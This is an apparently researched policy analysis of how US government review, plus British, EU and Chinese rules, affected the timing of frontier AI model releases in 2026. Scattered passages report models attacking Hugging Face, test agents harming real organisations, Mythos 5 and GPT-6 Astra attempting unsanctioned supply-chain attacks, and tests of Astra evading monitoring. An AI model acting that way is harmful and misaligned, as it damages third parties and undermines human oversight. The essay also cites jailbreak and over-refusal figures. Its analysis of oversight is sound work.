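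Besides staff and computing power, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to any new model that significantly advances abilities that matter for national security, and to that model's safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and show them its reports on hackers and other threats before publishing them.

None of these published promises gives the government a veto or commits Anthropic to wait for an answer. Lutnick's June 26 letter mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but Axios noted that the letter gave no details. Anthropic may have promised more in private.

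The company also proposed a common way to judge jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on four points:

- how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same things. It might score high on the third, because asking a model to fix some code takes little skill. If they had agreed on a scale, Anthropic and the government could at least have argued about the same question on June 12. But a score can't determine how much risk is acceptable, and a developer that helps write the scale has an interest in making most jailbreaks look minor.

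### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day that Lutnick let Mythos 5 return. It came in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, and Sol was the most capable. OpenAI had already spent a month showing the model to officials.

At the government's request, OpenAI first released the models to a small group of partners. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which sounds milder than the customer-by-customer approval Axios described. The partners could use the models through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex, but ordinary ChatGPT users did not yet have access.

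Lutnick reportedly called the company about the release. CAISI did further tests, and general release followed on July 9.

OpenAI complied but objected publicly, much as Altman had in the memo to staff quoted earlier. It argued that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and partners abroad, and should not become the long-term default. Its strongest point is about defenders, because the government's main reason for early access is to help people repair their systems. A preview for 20 organisations leaves out thousands of others whose systems have the same flaws. But a wider release would also give attackers access, so the strength of the objection depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

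OpenAI had some evidence that they worked. It had used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, methods that work across many kinds of request. It also reported that Sol could find flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own under the test conditions. These were OpenAI's own results, and Anthropic had published similar reassurances about Fable 5 before losing the model.

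OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for future releases. Anthropic went further and said the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as a law set out a transparent and fair procedure. According to Axios, both companies disliked case-by-case decisions and were pressing for a formal process.

### Comparing the two cases

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
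|---|---|---|
| When officials restricted it | Three days after general release | Before general release |
| How they did it | Export control order | Request |
| Who went without it | All customers, for about 18 days | All but about 20 organisations, for 13 days |
| Warning | Less than a day | A month of contact, but the customer vetting was a surprise |
| Conditions | New classifier and promises of closer cooperation | Limited preview and further tests |

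The small difference in days probably understates how much worse the episode was for Anthropic, because Fable 5 customers lost a model they were already using, while GPT-5.6 customers had to wait for a new one. Developers found automated jobs frozen halfway through, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Some Claude subscribers had been promised Fable 5 at no extra cost until June 22 and lost most of that period. When the model returned, Anthropic included it in their plans, with limits, for one more week.

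Customers also had legal work to do. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every internal tool that might send requests to the banned models and to check whether foreign employees or contractors could access them. It also suggested preparing for similar orders against other companies' models, so even a business that had never used Fable 5 might have to spend money because of the ban.

OpenAI's costs were easier to plan for. At the invented rate of $10 million a day used earlier, a 13-day delay would cost $130 million. An 18-day shutdown would cost $180 million in sales, plus the $300 million assumed earlier for lost trust and departing customers. The $130 million may be too high, because OpenAI's existing products stayed on sale, the 20 partners brought in some business, and OpenAI might have released the model in stages anyway. The delay affected other companies unevenly, since partners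 got a new tool two weeks before their competitors did.

Anthropic could have taken Fable 5 down itself on Friday afternoon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". A voluntary pause might have kept Mythos 5 running and spared Anthropic an order it had to explain to investors. But Anthropic would have had to withdraw a major product within 90 minutes because of a threat that nobody had described. And if the National Security Agency already wanted export controls, a pause might not have been enough.

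Anthropic had better options before the launch. It could have waited for Britain's AISI to finish testing, since the team had made real progress in a few days. It could have asked American officials for a written answer, or at least a named person to call if someone found a problem. It could have offered Fable 5 to a small group first, as OpenAI later did with GPT-5.6, so that any early shutdown would have affected fewer people. None of these steps would have ruled out an order, but a week's delay would have been a much smaller setback than what happened.

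OpenAI could have refused the request, since the June order gave officials no power to stop the launch. But after June 12, it would have been reckless to assume that officials had no other power. More realistically, OpenAI could have agreed on an end date for the preview and announced it. It told customers only that wider access would come "in the coming weeks", which was too vague for them to plan around.

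### Did the Fable 5 order make OpenAI comply?

The timing suggests that it did, since OpenAI accepted an unwelcome restriction two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a competitor. The day after the order, a person familiar with the matter described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not defy the White House. An administration official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government.

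GPT-5.6 was the first OpenAI model that clearly fit that description. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack, OpenAI found Sol competitive with Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, the older GPT-5.5 had scored 34% of the available points and Mythos Preview 69%.

OpenAI said it accepted the limits because it believed this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That reasoning also fits a company that expected refusal to cause a longer delay. Kessler made the threat explicit in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

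OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the Fable 5 order, so fear of a similar ban can't explain why it did so. The company had worked with government testers since 2024, and Trump had signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to their models. GPT-5.6's hacking ability would probably have attracted attention even without the problem with Fable 5.

OpenAI also had safety reasons to go slowly. It wrote that it was releasing the model in phases because the model's abilities had jumped and tests could not capture every way people might misuse it. OpenAI had no reason here to present a government demand as its own idea, as companies often do, because the same announcement criticised the government's process.

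OpenAI may also have found it easier to wait because Fable 5 was off the market when it agreed to the preview, so customers who couldn't get GPT-5.6 couldn't get its strongest rival either. From July 1, Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to everyone, but OpenAI stayed within the limits for the next eight days while most of its customers waited. This makes it more likely that OpenAI took the government's wishes seriously for their own sake, since a company thinking only about its rivals would have been impatient by then.

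The Fable 5 order may have affected officials more than it affected OpenAI. Officials had let one powerful model launch without objecting, then had to reverse themselves in public within three days. Vetting GPT-5.6's first customers was a way to avoid repeating that. The order therefore explains why OpenAI's preview was so strict better than it explains why OpenAI cooperated, since OpenAI was already willing to cooperate. Without the example of Fable 5, OpenAI might still have accepted a short preview, but it would have been in a stronger position to refuse the vetting of individual customers.

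## How much does review move release dates?

GPT-5.6 is the only launch in the table below that its developer openly held back because of the US government. Ordinary customers got it 13 days after OpenAI's chosen partners did. Companies attribute the longer delays of 2026 to their own safety work, though officials can also affect a schedule without anyone announcing it.

The table covers nine launches since June 2024, and a dash means the answer is unclear. It omits GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and the latest models from Meta and xAI, though officials may have tested them.

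| Model | Government testing before release? | Length of access | Limited preview | General release | Delay blamed on the US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Yes, by Britain's AISI | — | — | June 2024 | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | — | — | April 7, 2026 | None | None; Anthropic chose to hold it back |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Yes, American and British | Some weeks | None | June 9, 2026 | None before launch, then about 18 days off sale |
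| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Yes | About a month before the preview | June 26, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 13 days |
| 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google) | Yes | — | — | — | — |
| GPT-5.6 August update (OpenAI) | — | — | — | August 6, 2026 | — |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes, American and British | — | September 3, 2026 | Later in September 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | — | — | — | September 2026 | — |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | — | — | — | November 9, 2026 | — |

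The table understates how much testing happens, because CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations before most of these launches. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described that month's agreements as bringing in every major American frontier lab, but Meta was not among the five companies with agreements. An agreement doesn't show that a company submitted a particular model or waited for the results.

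### GPT-6 Astra and the August framework

OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, its first new flagship after the White House finished its review framework on August 1. Sam Altman said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it." He called the review "productive". OpenAI had been much less positive about the vetting of GPT-5.6's customers in June.

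Altman didn't say how long officials had Astra. If they received it after the White House briefed companies on August 4 and had finished their review when he spoke on September 2, they had it for at most 29 days, just within the 30-day limit. But OpenAI already had a testing agreement with CAISI and could have handed the model over earlier.

OpenAI delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks", according to a spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had paused everything after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, then took extra time to make the launch safe. OpenAI gave much the same reasons in its own September 1 account, which doesn't mention a government review.

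The White House gave a similar account. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in early August, an official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release, which implies that OpenAI made the decision itself.

Both sides had reasons to describe the delay this way. The White House wanted its framework to look voluntary, and OpenAI looked more responsible if the caution was its own. Still, OpenAI had named the government in June, when it wrote in GPT-5.6's system card that it was starting with a limited preview "at their request", and it could have done so again in September. Most likely, officials examined Astra during weeks when OpenAI was holding it back anyway.

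OpenAI also released Astra before Britain's AISI had finished testing how easily the model could evade monitoring during long tasks, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The American government was also one of Astra's first users. Forlini reported that it belonged to the small group of "alpha testers" who got the model's full hacking abilities so that they could protect important systems. One agency could have been using Astra to find flaws in its own networks while another was reviewing the model. Even with a complete log of when officials had access, it would be hard to tell which days were spent on review.

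### Other launches since August

OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 on August 6, two days after the White House briefing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes the update as a more capable model for ChatGPT, but the company kept the July versions in its coding tool. It is unclear whether officials saw the new version before its release. If they did, they probably saw it before the framework existed, since two days would have left little time for testing.

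It is also unclear whether OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna or treated its work with officials on Astra as enough. It added an appendix on both models to Astra's system card on September 22.

Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on November 9, along with Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model for approved organisations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model is better at coding and reasoning than its predecessors and generates text up to 30% faster. In June, Anthropic promised to show officials major advances early, which may cover this model depending on how much its hacking ability improved. It is unclear whether Anthropic submitted the model to officials or delayed the release for their review.

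The companies' own decisions caused longer waits that autumn than the 13 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its general release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks.

### Why delay is hard to measure

Measuring a delay requires knowing when the model would otherwise have been released. Developers keep their planned dates secret, partly so that competitors can't plan around them. They also change those dates often, for ordinary reasons such as a chip shortage or a bug. OpenAI's spokesperson admitted that Astra was late but didn't say by how much.

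A second problem is that government tests overlap with the developer's own work. Call *R* the day on which the developer would have released the model without a review, and *G* the day on which officials finish. A developer that waits for officials releases the model on whichever day comes later, so the review adds

max(0, *G* − *R*)

days. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards for Astra were ready on September 3 and officials had finished on August 31. The review then added nothing, even if it took a full 30 days. If the safeguards were ready on August 25 and officials finished on September 3, the review added nine days. Customers would have seen the same launch date in both cases.

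The formula also excludes time that a developer sets aside in advance. A company that expects a 30-day review can build 30 days into its schedule, as lawyers advise, and launch on time, even though it might have released the model a month earlier if it hadn't expected a review. This hidden delay should grow as review becomes routine, so a fall in the number of late launches could mean either that reviews had become faster or that companies had learned to plan for them.

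Comparing reviewed models with unreviewed ones doesn't show how much review delays release, because officials are most interested in the models that developers have the most reason to hold back. Astra is an extreme case. In one internal test, OpenAI asked it to break into a widely used web browser. It found several unknown flaws and built a working attack in 29 hours on a version that lacked some protections, then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Any careful company would have wanted more time with such a model, whether or not officials were reviewing it.

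OpenAI had behaved this way before the framework existed. In June 2025, as its models approached the threshold it had set for dangerous biological knowledge, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security.

Simply comparing release times for reviewed and unreviewed models could overstate the delay that review causes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reviewed models take eight weeks to get from the end of training to general release and unreviewed ones take three. If developers would have spent four of the five extra weeks strengthening the safeguards of their riskiest models anyway, review added only one week.

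A better method would be to compare models just above the government's threshold for hacking ability with models just below it. The two groups should be alike in most ways, except that officials ask to review the models above the threshold. But the threshold is classified, so only people with access to it can tell which group a model belongs in.

Comparing launches before and after August 1 isn't much better. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials were expected to base the framework on evaluations they were already doing, so little may have changed that day. Much else changed that summer. For example, OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run after the Hugging Face attack and did not restart it until August 28. That pause probably affected later models more than Astra, and a comparison of dates would wrongly count some of the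 lost time as an effect of the framework.

OpenAI launched Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6's general release. In those eight weeks, it paused training for two weeks, added new safeguards and went through a government review. Astra might have come out sooner without the review, but a delay of months would be hard to reconcile with those dates.

Officials could settle much of this by publishing the day they received each model and the day they sent their last comments. Neither date would help an attacker. Developers could add the day they finished their safeguards. OpenAI already keeps a dated list of changes to Astra's system card, so this would take very little extra work.

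### What counts as a release?

The length of the delay also depends on which launch date one uses. GPT-5.6 came out on June 26 for the 20 or so organisations in its preview, and on July 9 for everyone else.

| What counts as release | Launches in the table with a delay blamed on the government | Total days |
|---|---|---|
| First access for outside customers | None | 0 |
| General release | GPT-5.6 | 13 |
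| General release, plus days off sale afterwards | GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 | About 31 |

The June executive order uses something close to the first definition, so none of the 13 days GPT-5.6 spent in preview would count towards the order's 30-day limit.

Thirteen days may be too high an estimate of the government's effect, because OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6 in phases for its own safety reasons and might have held a shorter preview without being asked. But the estimate could also be too low, since OpenAI had spent a month showing the model to officials before the preview and might otherwise have launched earlier.

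The same difficulty arises with Anthropic's models, even though the government made no request. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations on April 7 and first sold a model of that class to the public 63 days later, when it released Fable 5 on June 9. Mythos Preview was on time under the first definition but never came out under the general-release definition.

Companies don't use the word "release" consistently either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said on September 3 that the company was releasing Astra "today". But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that only a limited set of organisations could use the model at first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get access "in the coming days".

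Even then, most customers got a restricted version of Astra. On tests that involved writing a working demonstration of an attack, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of the tasks, while the version for vetted defenders, which OpenAI calls Daybreak Blue, completed 92%. If a full release means ordinary customers can use all of a model's abilities, Astra's September launch wasn't one, and OpenAI has given no date for one.

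### Documented changes other than delay

Review could change what companies release, and to whom, without changing the launch date. The clearest example is the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the June ban. The classifier also caused more mistaken refusals.

OpenAI also strengthened Astra's safeguards, but it attributed this to its own safety rules and the lessons of the Hugging Face attack. In hacking tests designed to trick the models, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials may have suggested some of the improvements during their review, but nothing OpenAI or Altman said in September shows that they did.

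Stronger safeguards can inconvenience customers as much as a delay does. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards blocked 82.9% of the biology requests they were supposed to block, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's safeguards also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. A model that refuses too much can annoy users until the developer adjusts it, which may take longer than a two-week delay.

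Developers have also begun to sell separate versions for cybersecurity work. Anthropic has Mythos alongside Fable, OpenAI has GPT-5.6-Cyber and Daybreak Blue, and Google has 3.5 Flash Cyber. This lets a company sell a restricted model to the public without waiting until the full one is safe for everyone. Government pressure probably isn't the main cause, because Anthropic split off its hacking-capable model in April, two months before the executive order. The cybersecurity versions also bring in money, and Forlini reported that OpenAI sees sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue.

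Splitting a model into two versions doesn't guarantee that officials will treat them separately. The June ban covered both of Anthropic's versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Companies have also promised to involve the government earlier. OpenAI said within three days of the June order that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). This was a week before the ban on Fable 5, so the ban did not prompt OpenAI's promise. Anthropic made its promise after the ban. I am less certain that either company now submits models earlier than it used to, because there is no starting date for Astra's review to compare with GPT-5.6's.

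Limited previews of whole models have become shorter, if anything. The preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, and OpenAI planned only a few days for Astra's. Restrictions on hacking abilities have lasted longer. OpenAI wrote in a later system card for GPT-5.6 that it could keep reserving the most sensitive cyber and biological abilities for trusted defenders after the models became broadly available. A developer that can withhold those abilities separately has less reason to keep the rest of the model from the public.

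OpenAI's staff now have to wait as well. Employees could use Astra only after it passed alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its instructions and respects limits. The company then restricted its use for a time before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these rules because of its safety framework and the Hugging Face attack. The rules may have delayed the public launch, since OpenAI used what it learned in-house to design Astra's public safeguards.

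### Possible responses without good evidence

Developers might split a big advance into several small upgrades, each too minor to interest officials, but the number of recent updates is weak evidence that they do. OpenAI improved GPT-5.6 within a month of its general release, and Anthropic went from Fable 5 to 5.1 and then 5.2 in five months. Both companies have commercial reasons to update often, and OpenAI was already doing so in early 2025. The tactic would also work badly against the June order, because its threshold depends on what a model can do. A model already above the threshold would still be above it after a small upgrade.

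Companies could instead put more new features into products built on a model that officials have already seen. On September 29, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the existing model. An agent that works all day with access to a customer's accounts can do damage that the same model couldn't do in a chat window. If officials review only new models, they could miss this kind of launch. But there is no sign that OpenAI built dots to avoid a review, and it may have discussed them with officials.

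Review might also lead a developer to keep a finished model in-house for longer. The order's review window concerns release to others, so the company's own researchers can use the model while officials test it. Delay would therefore hurt the developer less, because a strong model could speed up work on its successor before it earned any money. A long review could then widen the gap between what AI companies can use and what everyone else can buy. Altman told Axios in September that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", but every developer has unreleased models, with or without a review. Showing that review had lengthened the period of internal use would require knowing when each company's staff first used a model and how long they would have had it to themselves anyway.

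## What have Britain, the EU and China done to release timing?

Britain asks developers to let it test new models. The EU requires them to document their models and assess the risks, and China reviews a chatbot before it opens to the public. Only China's system makes developers wait for official approval, and they can still publish a model's weights before they get it.

### Britain's access to new models

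British testing began with a meeting in Downing Street in May 2023, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak got Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei to agree to give his government access to new models before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak announced "early or priority access" the next month, while his staff were still working out what that meant.

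The government first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then ask for the same. Officials dropped the request after realising they could run their tests through a chat interface.

They still worried that the companies would watch the tests and train their models to pass them. Under the compromise, the companies kept no logs of the government's tests and did not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers did not enter classified information. Instead, they could ask about a harmless virus, for example, and infer how much the model would help with a dangerous one.

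At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Sunak said Britain's new institute would be ready to assess the next generation of models "before they're deployed next year". UKTN (2023) couldn't tell whether the arrangement was voluntary or binding, and Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, noted that there were few details.

By the spring of 2024 the promise seemed to be failing. Politico reported that only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had shared models with the institute before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The AI Safety Newsletter said Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model on the market, without leaving time for a British test. Anthropic's Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies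 couldn't meet burdensome requirements in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

The institute's statements from that time roughly fit the complaint. In May 2024 AISI wrote that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME later identified as one of the first the institute tested early. It is harder to judge whether the other companies broke a promise, because the phrase "early or priority access" didn't specify which models it covered or how early the access had to be.

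Access improved soon afterwards. Anthropic submitted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to AISI that June, and by October AISI had run several pre-release tests. It and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. According to TIME, AISI had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before release.

Those tests found weaknesses. In one version of Claude, testers could routinely get around the safeguards. But the institute often kept its results private and didn't say whether companies had acted on them, so it is hard to tell whether any early British test changed a model or delayed a launch. The institute never declares a model safe. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science of testing wasn't strong enough to rule out every risk.

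AISI got closer access in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave it tools and details of their safeguards that they had not made public, as it wrote that September. AISI also lists among its work alignment tests on an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2026 that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all shared frontier models with AISI before deployment.

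Testing itself has also created a risk. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents run by the institute took sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). On October 1 it described the security changes it had made and the work still to do. A developer that hands over a model with its safeguards switched off therefore has to consider what testers might accidentally let it do, as well as what they might find.

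All of this access depends on the companies' consent. Irving described the effect on the institute in early 2025: "We want to preserve our relationships with labs." In 2023 the Labour Party promised to make companies submit new models for independent tests before release. Labour has governed since July 2024, but British testing was still voluntary in September 2026.

### The American request of September 2026

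Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without giving it to the British institute. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. If so, Anthropic had changed its practice since Claude 3.

Anthropic's announcement gave a partial explanation. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company as saying that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that Anthropic was working with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad. This implies that the US government had some say over who got the model.

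British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to the *Financial Times*. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a fear in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier AI.

By contrast, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before launching it that same week, on September 3. The Cabinet Office mentioned this when reporters asked about Anthropic.

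On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head also advises on which models count as covered frontier models. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

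Astra doesn't necessarily contradict that. American officials also reviewed Astra, and if they went first, OpenAI could have followed the policy and still given the British institute some time before launch. Mythos 5.1 is different because the institute got no access before release.

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request, but Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and it is unclear whether it agreed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on September 22. By the time the request became public, the institute could no longer test those models before release.

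On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed the decision, so American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble at home. The reversal came 17 days after the request became public. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions.

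The institute has since tested at least one newer OpenAI model. On December 1, its Cyber and Autonomous Systems team published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off for the test, which suggests that the company was cooperating closely again. The team did not say whether it had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before the public release.

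### Two governments that each want the first look

A developer can usually satisfy two governments if both test at the same time. Suppose American testers want 30 days, British testers want 14, and the developer needs another 35 to finish its safeguards. If both governments start today, they finish before the developer does, so the reviews don't delay the release.

If Britain has to wait for the Americans to finish, its tests end on day 44 and the launch slips by nine days. At the earlier invented rate of $10 million a day, the delay would cost $90 million. The developer can avoid that cost by giving Britain only the five days between the end of the American review and the planned launch, or by leaving Britain out.

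If both governments insist on going first, the developer has to disappoint one of them, and it will probably choose the one that can do it less harm. The American government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market three months before the September request. Britain's institute can't block a release or fine a company that turns it away. A request from Washington was therefore enough to put the British tests at risk, even without a law behind it.

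The United States reasonably wants to repair its government systems first, but Britain runs much of the same software, so an exclusive American period leaves British hospitals and banks exposed for longer. If both countries get the model on the same day, both can start repairs, and the United States loses little unless it expects the British institute to leak or misuse the model.

A developer that drops the British tests also loses a chance to learn about flaws before launch. The British institute found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within hours, and Anthropic knew this before it released the model. The public loses information too, because the British institute still publishes many of its safety findings, while the American testing centre no longer publishes its own. On September 28, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, the British institute reported that in simulations the model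 carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

### What the EU requires at launch

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires a developer to do certain work by the time it places a general-purpose model on the European market. Officials can check that work afterwards, but the developer doesn't have to wait for approval before release.

Since August 2, 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. For models already on sale by that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

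The Act places more duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

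This early notice is the closest the Act comes to giving the Commission access to a model before release. A developer knows in advance roughly how much computing power a training run will use, so the Commission may hear about a model months before its launch. But the developer doesn't have to hand over the model at that point or delay its release.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Under the code, developers of models with systemic risk should give the Commission's AI Office a safety and security report on each model by launch, or shortly afterwards in some cases. They can release the model without waiting for the office to reply.

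OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

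Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to enforce these rules began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or order it off the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the limit would be $1.5 billion.

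The EU has also deferred the Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Those obligations cover AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit, so the deferral gives a company like OpenAI little relief when it launches a new frontier model.

The European rules should add little time to a careful developer's schedule, because it would test its model and write up the results anyway. They put more pressure on a developer that launches first and finishes the paperwork later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Europe's documentation rules were not yet in force then, but a developer that left its European documentation until after launch now would risk a fine.

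### Late launches in Europe

Several well-known AI products have reached Europe late, and people often blame the AI Act. The best-documented cases had other causes.

| Product | First launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy law |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Around the start of April 2025 | Competition law |
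| Llama 3.2 models that handle images | September 2024 | Withheld at launch | Mainly privacy law |

In June 2023, Google postponed Bard's European launch after Ireland's data protection regulator, which oversees many American technology companies for the EU, said Google hadn't given it enough information about privacy. That spring, Italy's regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks.

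Meta paused its assistant's European launch in June 2024, when the Irish regulator asked it to stop training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The assistant was already nine months late by then, so the request can't have caused the whole 18-month gap in the table.

The next month, Meta said it would withhold models that handle images from the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. Its main dispute was again over training data. When it released Llama 3.2, the licence for the image models excluded people and companies based in the EU, though they could still use the text-only versions.

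Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest technology companies open their products to rivals. That explanation fits the release dates. The law's strictest duties covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac, in American English, months before they could use it on an iPhone. The AI Act doesn't distinguish between phones and computers, so it can't explain the difference.

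The timing supports the same conclusion, since every case in the table began before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. The prospect of those duties may have made companies more cautious, and Meta's complaint about unpredictability was broad enough to include them. But a company worried about several laws has an incentive to blame the one it most wants changed. Better evidence that the Act affects release timing would be a frontier model released after August 2025 in the United States but not in Europe, whose developer could identify a specific duty in the Act it couldn't meet in time.

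Europe's privacy regulators have delayed AI products more visibly than its AI law has, because they were willing to step in before a launch or stop a running service. They were concerned with how companies used people's data, so the delays gave nobody extra time to check models for dangerous hacking or biological abilities.

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any popular chatbot, the company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. This requirement works like a licence, because the company can't lawfully open the service until officials accept the filing.

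The process has four main steps:

1. The developer checks its training data, its safeguards and the model's answers against a national standard.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
3. Provincial officials try out the service and pass the application to the national regulator.
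4. If the regulator accepts the filing, the service gets a number that it must display, and it can open to everyone.

The standard published in February 2024 lists 31 risks, many of which concern political content, discrimination and people's legal rights. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything.

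None of this measures how well a model can break into a computer network, so a model could pass easily and still have the abilities that worried American officials about Fable 5.

The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, or about 15 more a month, and it has continued to add to the list. One company can have several services on the list. Apps that use someone else's filed model can go through a simpler local registration, and the regulator counts them separately.

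Waiting times are less well documented. The Measures set no deadline for the review. In July 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't clear. The company asked its competitors what to change and passed on the second attempt. The whole process took several months.

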